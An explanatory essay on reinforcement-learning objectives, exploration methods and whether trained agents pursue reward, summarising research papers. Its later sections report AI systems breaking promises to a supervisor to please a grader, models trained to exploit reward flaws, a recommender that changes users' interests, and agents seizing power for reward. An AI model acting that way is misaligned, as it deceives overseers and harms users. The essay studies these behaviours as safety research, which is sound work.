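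In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) show how to learn a value function for this objective when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent has already received 6 and can choose between an even chance of 12 or 0 and an even chance of 9 or 7. With no discounting, the first gamble gives an average maximum of 9, since the agent keeps its 6 if it draws 0, and the second gives 8. Without the earlier 6, the averages would be 6 and 8, and the agent should choose the second. The value function therefore needs the highest reward so far, $y$, as an extra input:

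$$\hat{V}^\pi(s,y) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(y, \hat{G}_t) \mid s_t = s\big].$$

At each step, the agent replaces $y$ with $\max(r_t, y)/\gamma$ so that $y$ stays comparable with later, discounted rewards. With this addition, a Bellman-like equation holds again, and so does a matching version of the policy gradient theorem.

Veviurko and colleagues tested the objective with PPO and with TD3, another actor-critic method. In a maze with rewards at intervals along the route, the ordinary versions often settled for an intermediate reward when the intervals were long, while the versions that maximised the highest reward kept reaching the goal. On two tasks where a robot arm pushes or slides a puck to a target, TD3 learned with the new objective but failed completely with the ordinary one.

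They suggest two reasons. The agent loses nothing by leaving an intermediate reward, because $y$ already records it. The new objective also relies less on bootstrapping, because at the goal the target for the value estimate is just the reward, whereas an ordinary target also includes a changing estimate of later rewards. Standard methods were already known to fail on the robot-arm tasks without special techniques, and the comparison didn't include those techniques. The results therefore show an advantage over ordinary TD3, but not over the best methods for reaching goals.

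## What makes an agent explore, and what is lost without return maximisation?

An agent can learn about an action only from episodes that contain it, whether or not it has a value function. Trying an unfamiliar action often lowers the immediate reward, and the information gained helps only with later choices. Training on immediate rewards therefore gives an agent no incentive to explore. Training on the whole return can provide that incentive, but most agents that maximise return don't account for the worth of information either, so their designers add exploration separately.

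### What information is worth

An agent chooses repeatedly between two machines. The first always pays 1. The second is untried, with a 20% chance that it always pays 3 and an 80% chance that it always pays nothing. One try settles the matter. The expected payment from that try is 0.6, so it costs 0.4 compared with using the first machine. If the second machine turns out to be the good one, the agent earns 2 more at every later choice. The expected gain from trying it once is therefore

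$$-0.4 + 0.2 \times 2 \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is positive when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the gain is 3.2. At $\gamma = 0$ only the cost of 0.4 remains, so a myopic agent has no reason to try.

This calculation treats what the agent knows as part of its state. A policy that makes every decision this way is Bayes-optimal. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call it the gold standard for exploration, but it is infeasible to compute for most problems. An ordinary agent compares single estimates of each action's value. It estimates the second machine's average payment at 0.6, so it stays with the first, even at $\gamma = 0.9$.

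The usual remedy is dithering, or adding randomness to the agent's choices, such as the occasional random action in Q-learning. With dithering, the agent would soon find the better machine here, but it would also keep trying machines it already knew to be bad. Dithering works much less well when the agent must take many steps to reach the information.

### A treasure at the end of a chain

Osband and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a diver in an $N \times N$ grid. The diver starts in the top left corner, and at each step sinks one row and moves left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure, with a reward of $1$, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$, with equal probability. The diver opens the chest only by moving right at all $N$ steps. Each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, and each move left gives $0$. The diver must also learn which of two actions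 moves right in each cell.

With 20 rows, a diver who moves at random opens the chest about once in a million episodes ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576). With 50 rows, this falls to about once in $10^{15}$ episodes.

| How the diver explores | Episodes needed with 20 rows |
|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest expected return | May never learn |
| Also tries actions that give information at the next step | May never learn |
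| Adds random actions | On the order of a million |
| Assumes treasure until it sees otherwise | At most 20 |
| Assumes treasure in a random half of episodes | About 40 |

The first diver expects an average of 0 from the chest, so moving towards the chest seems to bring only penalties. The second learns which action moves right in the first cell and then stops, because repeating that action reveals nothing new at the next step. The optimistic diver moves right wherever it knows how, and learns which action moves right in at least one more cell each episode. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, because the diver accepts several uninformative steps to reach a place where it can learn.

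More data wouldn't help an agent that starts with random behaviour and follows the policy gradient. Even if the chest holds treasure, moving right at the start carries an expected penalty of about 0.001, including later moves, for a one in 524,288 chance of the treasure. Moving left carries no penalty. The exact gradient therefore points away from the chest, and a perfect critic for the random policy would also assign a higher value to moving left.

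Optimism helps because the values describe the best plausible behaviour instead of the agent's current behaviour. If the diver assumes there is treasure, the Bellman equation gives moving right a value of 0.9995 in the last cell, 0.999 in the one before, and 0.99 at the start. To choose its first move, the diver then only has to compare 0.99 with 0. At $\gamma = 0$ the same optimism would affect only the last cell, which the diver would hardly ever reach.

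### Carrying uncertainty back through the values

Optimism is hard to compute in large problems, so Osband and colleagues use random values instead. Their method, randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), adds noise to every recorded reward before each episode and recomputes all the action-values from the altered records. The agent then picks the highest action-value at every step. If the records contain $n$ tries of action $a$ in state $s$, the new estimate is essentially

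$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[r_i + z_i + \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s'_i,a')\Big],$$

where each $z_i$ is random noise with variance $v$. The noise added to the average has variance $v/n$, so it has its full effect after one try and almost none after a thousand. A poorly known action sometimes gets a very high estimate, and the maximum passes that estimate back to earlier states. The agent then heads for the action from far away. The idea comes from Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one plausible set of estimates at random and acts as if it were true.

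The agent must keep the same random values for a whole episode. If the diver redrew them at every step, it would be optimistic only half the time, and would again move right 20 times in a row in only about one in a million episodes.

For a version with a table of values, Osband and colleagues prove that the average reward lost per episode falls towards zero as the number of episodes $L$ grows. Under their assumptions about the environment, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it is at most proportional to

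$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{|X||A|}{L}},$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $|X|$ the number of states at each step and $|A|$ the number of actions. For the diver, this suggests a learning time proportional to $N^5$. With 20 rows that is no better than $2^N$, leaving aside constant factors, but with 50 rows it is more than three million times smaller.

In their experiments, learning times roughly followed this prediction when the agent stored its values in a table. When the agent instead represented its values with a limited set of linear features, the learning time grew only with about the square of $N$. This test was favourable because the researchers had built features that could represent the correct values exactly. When they added errors to the features, the method still worked with small errors but failed with large ones.

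They also trained neural networks to swing up a pole that hangs from a cart. The agent receives a small penalty for every push and a reward only while the pole is upright, steady and near the middle of the track. An agent that explored through random actions learned to stay still. RLSVI with 20 networks, each trained on different random parts of the data, learned to swing the pole up. At the start of each episode, this agent picked one network at random and followed its values.

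Osband and colleagues designed both tasks so that dithering would fail. They acknowledge that famous programs for Atari games and Go used simple exploration, though with enormous amounts of data. Deep exploration matters most when data are hard to collect or an agent is unlikely to reach rewards by chance.

### Learning how to explore

An agent can also learn to explore through meta-reinforcement learning, in which it trains on many related tasks with a memory of what has happened in the current one. If training maximises the reward over a series of episodes, information from the first episode can raise the reward in the rest. However, *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) found that leading methods of this kind fail to explore when exploring lowers the reward in early episodes. They fail for much the same reason as the diver who learns to move left. The paper proposes training one policy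 to explore and another to exploit, which did much better in such tasks.

Agents sometimes explore even without an incentive to do so. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents on bandit problems and small grids with no bonus for exploring. The agents sought information as long as the tasks had a recurring structure and the agents could remember earlier results. They sometimes still did so under myopic training, which removes the incentive to explore by giving an action no credit for later rewards. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to an effect similar to Thompson sampling, in which an agent that is unsure which action is best may vary its choices and so gather information as a by-product.

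### Exploring without a task reward

Designers can also reward exploration directly with an exploration bonus, an extra reward that shrinks as a state becomes familiar, for example in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. An agent that maximises return will pass through familiar states to reach a distant bonus, whereas a myopic agent only pursues bonuses one step away. The bonus changes the objective, but this effect fades as the bonus shrinks.

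If the designer removes the task reward and keeps only the bonus, the agent still maximises a return, but this return no longer measures success at the task. In the toy problem, quitting in M is as novel as finishing, so the agent has no lasting preference for the reward of 3. The designer's measure of novelty determines what the agent pursues.

| What the agent gets rewarded for | What it pursues |
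|---|---|
| Visiting rare states | Places it has seldom been |
| Errors in its own predictions | Places where its predictions are poor |
| Distance from other visited states | A wide variety of states |
| Influence over future states ("empowerment") | Situations where its actions make a difference |
| Low surprise | Stable, predictable situations |

The last row shows that an agent without a task reward doesn't have to seek novelty. Novelty rewards also change as the agent learns. A state that gives a reward early in training may give none later, so there is usually no fixed best policy.

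Rewarding an agent for prediction errors has a well-known weakness, the noisy TV problem. A screen that shows random images is impossible to predict, so an agent may watch it forever without learning anything. The errors come from chance rather than the agent's ignorance, so more experience doesn't reduce them.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward based on how well the current state and action predict later states. The method, C-TeC, trains one neural network to represent the current state and action, and another to represent a state from later in the same episode. Training pulls the two representations together when they come from the same episode and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The reward is the distance between the representations, so it is high when the later state is hard to predict from the current state and action.

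If the representations were perfect, the expected reward would be

$$-D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(s_f \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(s_f)\big] = H[S_f \mid s,a] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_f)\big],$$

where $s_f$ is a later state, $p(s_f)$ is how often it appears as a later state in the agent's records, and the entropy $H$ measures how varied the possible futures are. For example, imagine four rooms that appear equally often in the records. An action that always leads to the same room has a reward of $-\log 4$, or about −1.39. One that leads to either of two rooms with equal probability has −0.69, and one that can lead to any of the four has 0. The agent therefore prefers a crossroads to a dead end.

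The second term also favours futures the agent has seen before. An action that always led to a room with only 1% of the recorded visits would have a reward of −4.6. In its ideal form, then, the method rewards varied futures among known states rather than rare states. In practice, errors in the representations add to the reward, which probably draws the agent towards less familiar places as well. Random images that change at every step don't help to match a state with its future, so the representations can leave them out. In a test with a noisy TV, the noise did not affect the method's performance.

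Mohamed and colleagues maximised this reward with PPO and with SAC, another actor-critic method. They gave the agents no task reward and counted how many different positions each one reached. C-TeC agents reached more positions than agents trained with three earlier curiosity methods in two mazes and a robot-arm task. In one maze, a simulated humanoid trained with C-TeC learned to escape by jumping over the wall, which no agent trained with the other methods learned to do. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game, C-TeC agents unlocked more achievements than those trained with the alternatives.

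C-TeC had mixed results against ETD, a closely related method that rewards distance in time from earlier states. The two did about equally well in one maze, C-TeC did better in another maze and in a survival game, and ETD did better with the robot arm. The researchers tried several settings for C-TeC but used the published settings for ETD, which may have favoured C-TeC. Wide coverage is only a first step towards solving a task, and the researchers leave combining exploration and task rewards to future work.

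### Language models explore by sampling

Language-model training usually has no exploration bonus. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration comes mainly from the random sampling of tokens. Developers can adjust it by changing the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens, or by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of the policy's randomness.

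This is a form of dithering, and it works only because pretraining has already made sensible answers likely. A model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular 20-token answer once in $10^{100}$ attempts. A pretrained model may solve the same problem once in a hundred attempts.

Even that can be too rare, because GRPO and RLOO get no learning signal from a group in which every answer fails. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $K$ answers in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^K$.

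| Success probability | Groups of 8 without a success | Groups of 64 without a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% |

A critic doesn't solve this problem. If it correctly predicted a success rate of 1% for the prompt, every failed answer would have an advantage of about −0.01. Training would make them all slightly less likely, without giving the model a right answer to learn from.

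A curriculum can help by starting with easier problems or by giving the model part of a solution. If this raises the success probability from 0.01 to 0.3, the share of groups of 8 attempts without a success falls from 92% to 6%.

### Why training makes answers less varied

Training can also reduce a model's initial exploration. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) explains that updates reinforce the successes a model samples often, so valid solutions it rarely samples become even less likely by comparison.

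We can see this in a simple case with a separate parameter for each of a model's methods. Let two correct methods have probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let $J$ be the overall success rate. If the probabilities come from a softmax, the standard way to turn parameters into probabilities, following the policy gradient at learning rate $\eta$ changes their ratio at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \eta\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - J).$$

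If the methods have probabilities of 20% and 5%, the right-hand side is positive, so the common method becomes more likely relative to the rare one, even though both always earn a reward of 1. Sampling makes this worse, because about two thirds of groups of 8 contain no example of the rare method. The objective does not correct this, as the FlowRL example showed.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning consistently reduces the variety of a model's answers, even on problems it hasn't solved yet. The reduction is particularly harmful on those problems, because the model can only find a solution by varying its answers.

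### New solutions, or old ones more often?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches language models new ways to solve problems or only makes existing ones more likely. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. If each answer to a problem is independently right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one is right is $1-(1-p)^k$.

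A model can improve at $k = 1$ and get worse at large $k$, as this example with two problems shows.

| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark,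 a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems with 128 attempts than its trained version did.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, there were 25 problems that the base model solved only rarely, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. Results were similar for programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

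Dropping the critic doesn't seem to be the cause. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with PPO and five critic-free methods, including GRPO and RLOO, and found only small differences in both pass@1 and pass@256. With every method, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a much smaller test, costing about three dollars, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. It calls the result decisive, which seems too strong, because solving 19 out of 30 problems instead of 20 out of 30 would produce the same fall.

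Deciding what counts as a new solution is harder. A diver who moves at random also finds the treasure eventually, so with enough attempts random behaviour already "contains" the best policy. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. Even so, raising a success rate from one in a thousand to one in two makes a large difference in use, especially when nobody can check a thousand answers.

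The results also come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained with the methods of early 2025. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the results. The findings therefore don't set a limit for later systems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion when training follows a curriculum.

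### Keeping answers varied

Simple remedies have had limited success. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's. This slightly improved its results over many attempts, but they were still worse than the base model's. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 during training also helped only slightly. A penalty for drifting from the original model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, although one might expect it to preserve variety.

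Another approach is to train on pass@k, so that the model maximises the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, this chance is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its derivative is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k = 8$, a small gain in $p$ has a weight of about 7.5 at $p = 0.01$ but only 0.06 at $p = 0.5$, so training does little to reinforce a method that already works half the time. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* describes research in which a larger $k$ kept the policy more random, solved more problems at least once and restarted learning on hard tasks where ordinary training had stalled. The model still maximises an expected score, but for a set of answers instead of a single one.

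Other researchers reward unusual final answers, unfamiliar internal representations or differences between whole answers, much like the novelty bonuses for robots and games. Some train several policies and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty, which is closer to the random values of RLSVI. Because these methods measure novelty differently and researchers have tested them in different settings, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* concludes that no exploration method for language models is yet established.

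A model that learns from a stronger model does not have to find solutions by chance. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. The smaller model could learn solutions that it would rarely or never have sampled itself, but this requires a teacher that has already found them.

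## Does the trained agent itself pursue return?

Even when the training objective is expected return, the trained agent may aim at something else, or at nothing. A policy-gradient update can reinforce successful behaviour without giving the agent the goal of earning a high return.

In the toy problem, the fully trained policy consists of two probabilities, both close to 1, for waiting in S and finishing in M. This policy earns the highest possible return, but neither probability represents reward. If the designer stopped training and moved the reward of 3 from finishing to quitting, the policy would keep finishing, whereas an agent that pursued reward and knew about the change would quit. In the original problem both agents behave identically, so their returns can't show which one pursues reward.

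### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Some AI safety researchers argue that policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO don't generally produce reward optimisers. A reward optimiser here is an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward arrives just after the robot has recognised some rubbish and moved its gripper, so the update strengthens the computations behind those steps. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but training has never strengthened a plan to press it. A robot that already cares about clearing rubbish also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead.

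Methods such as Q-learning provably find the best policy, which would include pressing the button, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A real robot that did so would soon destroy itself, so the proofs don't show that it would learn to press the button.

Selecting policies for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because it also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal. The researchers use evolution to answer another objection, that this selection should produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected organisms for leaving descendants, but people don't make all their decisions with that aim.

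A better version of this reply is that, even if each update only reinforces past behaviour, engineers across the field compare training methods and keep those whose agents score highest on many tasks. A policy from a powerful general-purpose method should therefore look more like a reward maximiser than one from a simple method that was just good enough for an experiment.

The two views make different predictions mainly about situations that didn't occur in training.

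| Situation | If reward only reinforces past behaviour | If engineers' selection matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training tasks | High reward | High reward |
| A shortcut to reward that the agent used in training | The agent uses it more often | The agent uses it more often |
| A shortcut that the agent never tried | The agent usually ignores it | The agent becomes more likely to use it as methods improve |

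Both sides accept that a trained policy doesn't necessarily act to maximise reward. What engineers test also limits the argument from selection. Varied tests rule out accidental goals such as reaching red objects, because an agent with that goal fails when the colours change. But if the intended task and the reward coincide in every test, selection can't favour an agent that pursues one over an agent that pursues the other.

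Language models weaken the case against expecting trained agents to pursue reward. The robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model's pretraining text includes discussion of graders, scores and reinforcement learning. The model can therefore reason about its grader from the start of reinforcement learning, and if that reasoning leads to high reward, the updates will reinforce it. A leading proponent of the original argument acknowledged this in 2025.

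### Estimates of success inside a policy

An agent could also contain an estimate of its return without pursuing that return. Removing the critic eliminates one learned estimate of return, but the policy network may have formed another.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, motivate the search for such an estimate with a formula for the best policy when the objective includes a bonus for randomness:

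$$\log \pi^*(a|s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus and $Q^*$ and $V^*$ include it. The formula links a policy to advantages, but not to values. If both action-values in S rose by 100, the state's value would also rise by 100 and the policy would stay the same. A policy can therefore be optimal without containing an estimate of return, so only experiments can show whether a particular network has one.

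Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts whether its answer will be correct. They then removed most of the probe's inputs and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough for it to predict about as well. They call these "value neurons". (A neuron here is one coordinate of the model's internal state.)

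The probe's predictions were only moderately accurate before the model had written anything. Across four models and two sets of questions, it ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone gave 62%, and was a better predictor than the probe for the smallest model. In a separate test, the probe's figure at the end of an answer was mostly above 80%.

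A second kind of probe predicted changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next, which are much like TD errors. Xu and colleagues estimated the true changes by sampling continuations, and kept only paragraphs that changed the chance by more than 30 percentage points. When they used this probe to choose among four possible next steps, average accuracy on mathematics problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random. The activations therefore contain some information about progress within an answer, as well as about the difficulty of the question.

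In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used mostly simpler, linear probes and read the activations just before the answer began. They compared three reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on mathematics problems. The model answered each problem five times, and its most frequent answer counted as its final answer. The last three columns show how often each method ranked a success above a failure.

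| Reasoning setting | Model's accuracy | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe did worse as the model reasoned for longer. The information may still be there in a less accessible form, since the non-linear probe did nearly as well at the high setting as at the low one. But in another test, where the probes had to predict the model's success rate, the non-linear probe lost more accuracy than the linear one. The outcome of a longer answer can also depend more on steps the model hasn't taken yet.

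These probes partly detect how hard a question looks. On a set of competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted how difficult human students had found each problem (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). But the probe trained on the model's results predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty scores did, so the activations also contain information specific to the model.

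### Does the estimate come from the critic?

Xu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with two versions that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning. In each model, they identified the 1% of neurons that mattered most to the probe. About 45% of the base model's top neurons were also among each trained model's top neurons, compared with 1% expected by chance. This suggests that the base model had an estimate of success before reinforcement learning, so neither a critic nor return maximisation had to create it.

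The comparison wasn't designed to test the effect of a critic. The two trained models came from different training pipelines, and the paper doesn't identify which used a critic. The overlap also shows only where the neurons are, not whether reinforcement learning made their predictions more accurate. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without a critic on the same problems and compare the probes.

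The result of such a test might depend on the architecture. If the critic is a separate copy of the language model, its training doesn't directly change the policy network. In some other agents, the policy and the critic share early layers, so training the critic also shapes the activations the policy uses.

Finding a value estimate in a model doesn't show that the model uses it, so Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on mathematics problems. Averaged over four layers, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. In one of these layers, zeroing the value neurons hardly affected the model's recall of facts.

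This shows that the neurons matter for reasoning, but perhaps not because they track reward. Any component that long calculations depend on would produce a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that some of the neurons may just have unusually large activations. A more specific test would increase the estimate for one option and check whether the model chose it more often.

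### An outer loop can bring back the future

Myopic training raises the same issue in reverse, because another part of the training process may restore the long-term incentive that it removes.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The agent's reward depends on that action, which it doesn't observe.

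| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. If the agent cooperates with a fixed probability $c$, its average reward is

$$c - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(c - 1),$$

which is highest when it always cooperates. A myopic agent learns only from the immediate cost of cooperating, so it should learn to defect. Agents trained with REINFORCE at $\gamma = 0$ almost always did.

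Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the bottom 20% of agents by reward with copies of the top 20% and slightly changes every agent's learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained with $\gamma = 0$.

The outer loop can favour cooperation even if it compares rewards from only a single step. An agent that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so its current reward tends to be higher. When Krueger and colleagues instead used REINFORCE as the outer loop, to maximise the total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

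Q-learning sometimes cooperated even without an outer loop. In three of five runs with $\gamma = 0$, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Suppose it takes its less preferred action 5% of the time. While it prefers cooperating, cooperation earns an average of −0.05. If it switches to defecting, the average reward for defection soon falls to −0.45. The agent now rarely cooperates, so its estimate for cooperation stays close to the old value and it switches back. Its estimate for defection then recovers slowly, because it rarely defects. The agent therefore acts as if it were optimising the next step's reward, but only because it can't observe what its rewards depend on.

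To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent benefited from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in some small populations with very short intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Moving the agents around didn't work well in a simulated news service, where a program predicted which articles users would click. The program could improve its accuracy by learning users' interests, by changing those interests, or by driving away users who were hard to predict. Population-based training improved accuracy faster and changed both the users' interests and the mix of users more. The simulation had these effects built in, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can strengthen them but doesn't measure how large they are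 on real news sites.

These agents didn't need long-term goals. In the prisoner's dilemma, the REINFORCE policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. The long-term incentive came from the process for selecting which agents to keep. A developer who trains several agents myopically and keeps the one with the best long-term results runs a similar outer loop by hand. Selection by engineers could favour reward-seeking agents in the same way.

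### Can myopic training produce a far-sighted agent?

Critics of myopic training also object that, even without an outer loop, an agent may learn to plan far ahead because planning helps it earn immediate approval.

Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an overseer rates how much each paragraph contributes to the book. The agent never gets credit for later paragraphs, but planning the plot can help it write a better current paragraph. Similarly, an agent trained with MONA should earn more approval if it can predict an action's long-term impact.

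The critics support this with an equivalence. Let $M(s,a)$ be the immediate feedback for an action, including any approval. An ordinary agent with discount factor $\gamma$ has the same optimal policy if its reward is

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

This is the Bellman equation rearranged, with $M$ in place of $Q^*$. In the toy problem, suppose the feedback is 1 for taking, 1.1 for waiting, 3 for finishing and 0 for quitting. The converted reward for waiting is 1.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.6, and the other rewards stay the same. An ordinary agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ then gets a return of −1.6 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.1 for waiting and then finishing, so it also prefers waiting to taking the 1. The critics argue that if both kinds of training favour the same behaviour, they may also favour the same kind of planning.

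*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some evidence that planning can develop without a designer building it in. It defines planning as forming plans, evaluating their consequences and using them to choose actions. The researchers looked for plans in an agent's activations, then changed those activations to make the agent form and carry out different plans. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the changes affected what the agent did. But the experiment didn't involve myopic training, and it concerned plans rather than estimates of return.

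The equivalence assumes that the agent can't influence how it gets its feedback. If an action raised every later reward, whatever the agent did next, only the ordinary agent would get credit for the increase. The two methods would then reinforce different behaviour even if both agents could plan.

Supporters of myopic training accept that it needn't produce a myopic agent. They mainly argue that errors in approval do less harm than errors in reward. If an agent is rewarded only for the berries it collects, its best long-term policy may involve seizing power to collect more. An overseer who judged each action would probably disapprove of the steps towards seizing power. Critics reply that to train a capable agent, an overseer must foresee the consequences of complicated plans, and the overseer's approval may then contain the same errors as a reward based on those consequences. This dispute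 is about which behaviour earns positive feedback, so it doesn't settle what an agent with learned foresight would do after training, when nobody approves or disapproves of its actions.

### Do language models seek reward?

Recent experiments suggest that some language models adjust their behaviour to what they believe a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on artificial documents to give them opposite beliefs about the grader. They then put the copies in the same situation and compared their choices.

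In one test, a late version of OpenAI's o3 from training focused on capabilities had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The model often made this choice explicit in its written reasoning.

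Either result alone would be hard to interpret, because a model might break its promise because it cares about the task, or keep it because it cares about honesty. The difference between the results is more informative, because the two copies faced the same situation and differed mainly in their beliefs about the grader.

The tendency to side with the grader generally increased during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after training it to exploit flaws in its rewards. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33% to 86%, so the method detects a change the researchers deliberately produced.

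These results count against the claim that reward rarely influences a trained model's choices. But they don't refute the proposed mechanism, since updates can reinforce reasoning about a grader just as they can reinforce recognising rubbish. They also don't show that reward is the model's final goal, because a model that is unsure what its developers want might treat the grader's preferences as a clue.

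A stronger test would be to tell the model clearly that its developers want one thing and the grader rewards another. If the model consistently followed the grader, including on unfamiliar tasks, that would be good evidence of reward-seeking. If it understood the difference and consistently gave up reward to do what the developers wanted, that would be evidence against it. A model's failure to take a hidden shortcut would show little, because it might not know the shortcut exists.

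An agent's written reasoning can help show whether it pursues return, but a mention of a grader isn't enough. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a separate language model to judge private reasoning about requests from users who claim to be graders. The judge records whether the reasoning mentions the grader, whether it gives the grader or the score as a reason to answer, and whether it expresses suspicion of a test. Only giving the grader or the score as a reason is direct evidence that reward influenced the decision, and even then the stated reason may not be the real one.

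A model's internal estimates could provide a further check on whether it pursues reward, but so far they don't separate reward from correctness. Xu and colleagues trained their probes to predict correct answers, which are also the answers that earn reward. Researchers could instead give a model problems with known errors in the answer key. An estimate of reward should then be high for the answer in the key, and an estimate of correctness for the true answer. Researchers could then change each estimate to see which one, if either, affects what the model writes.
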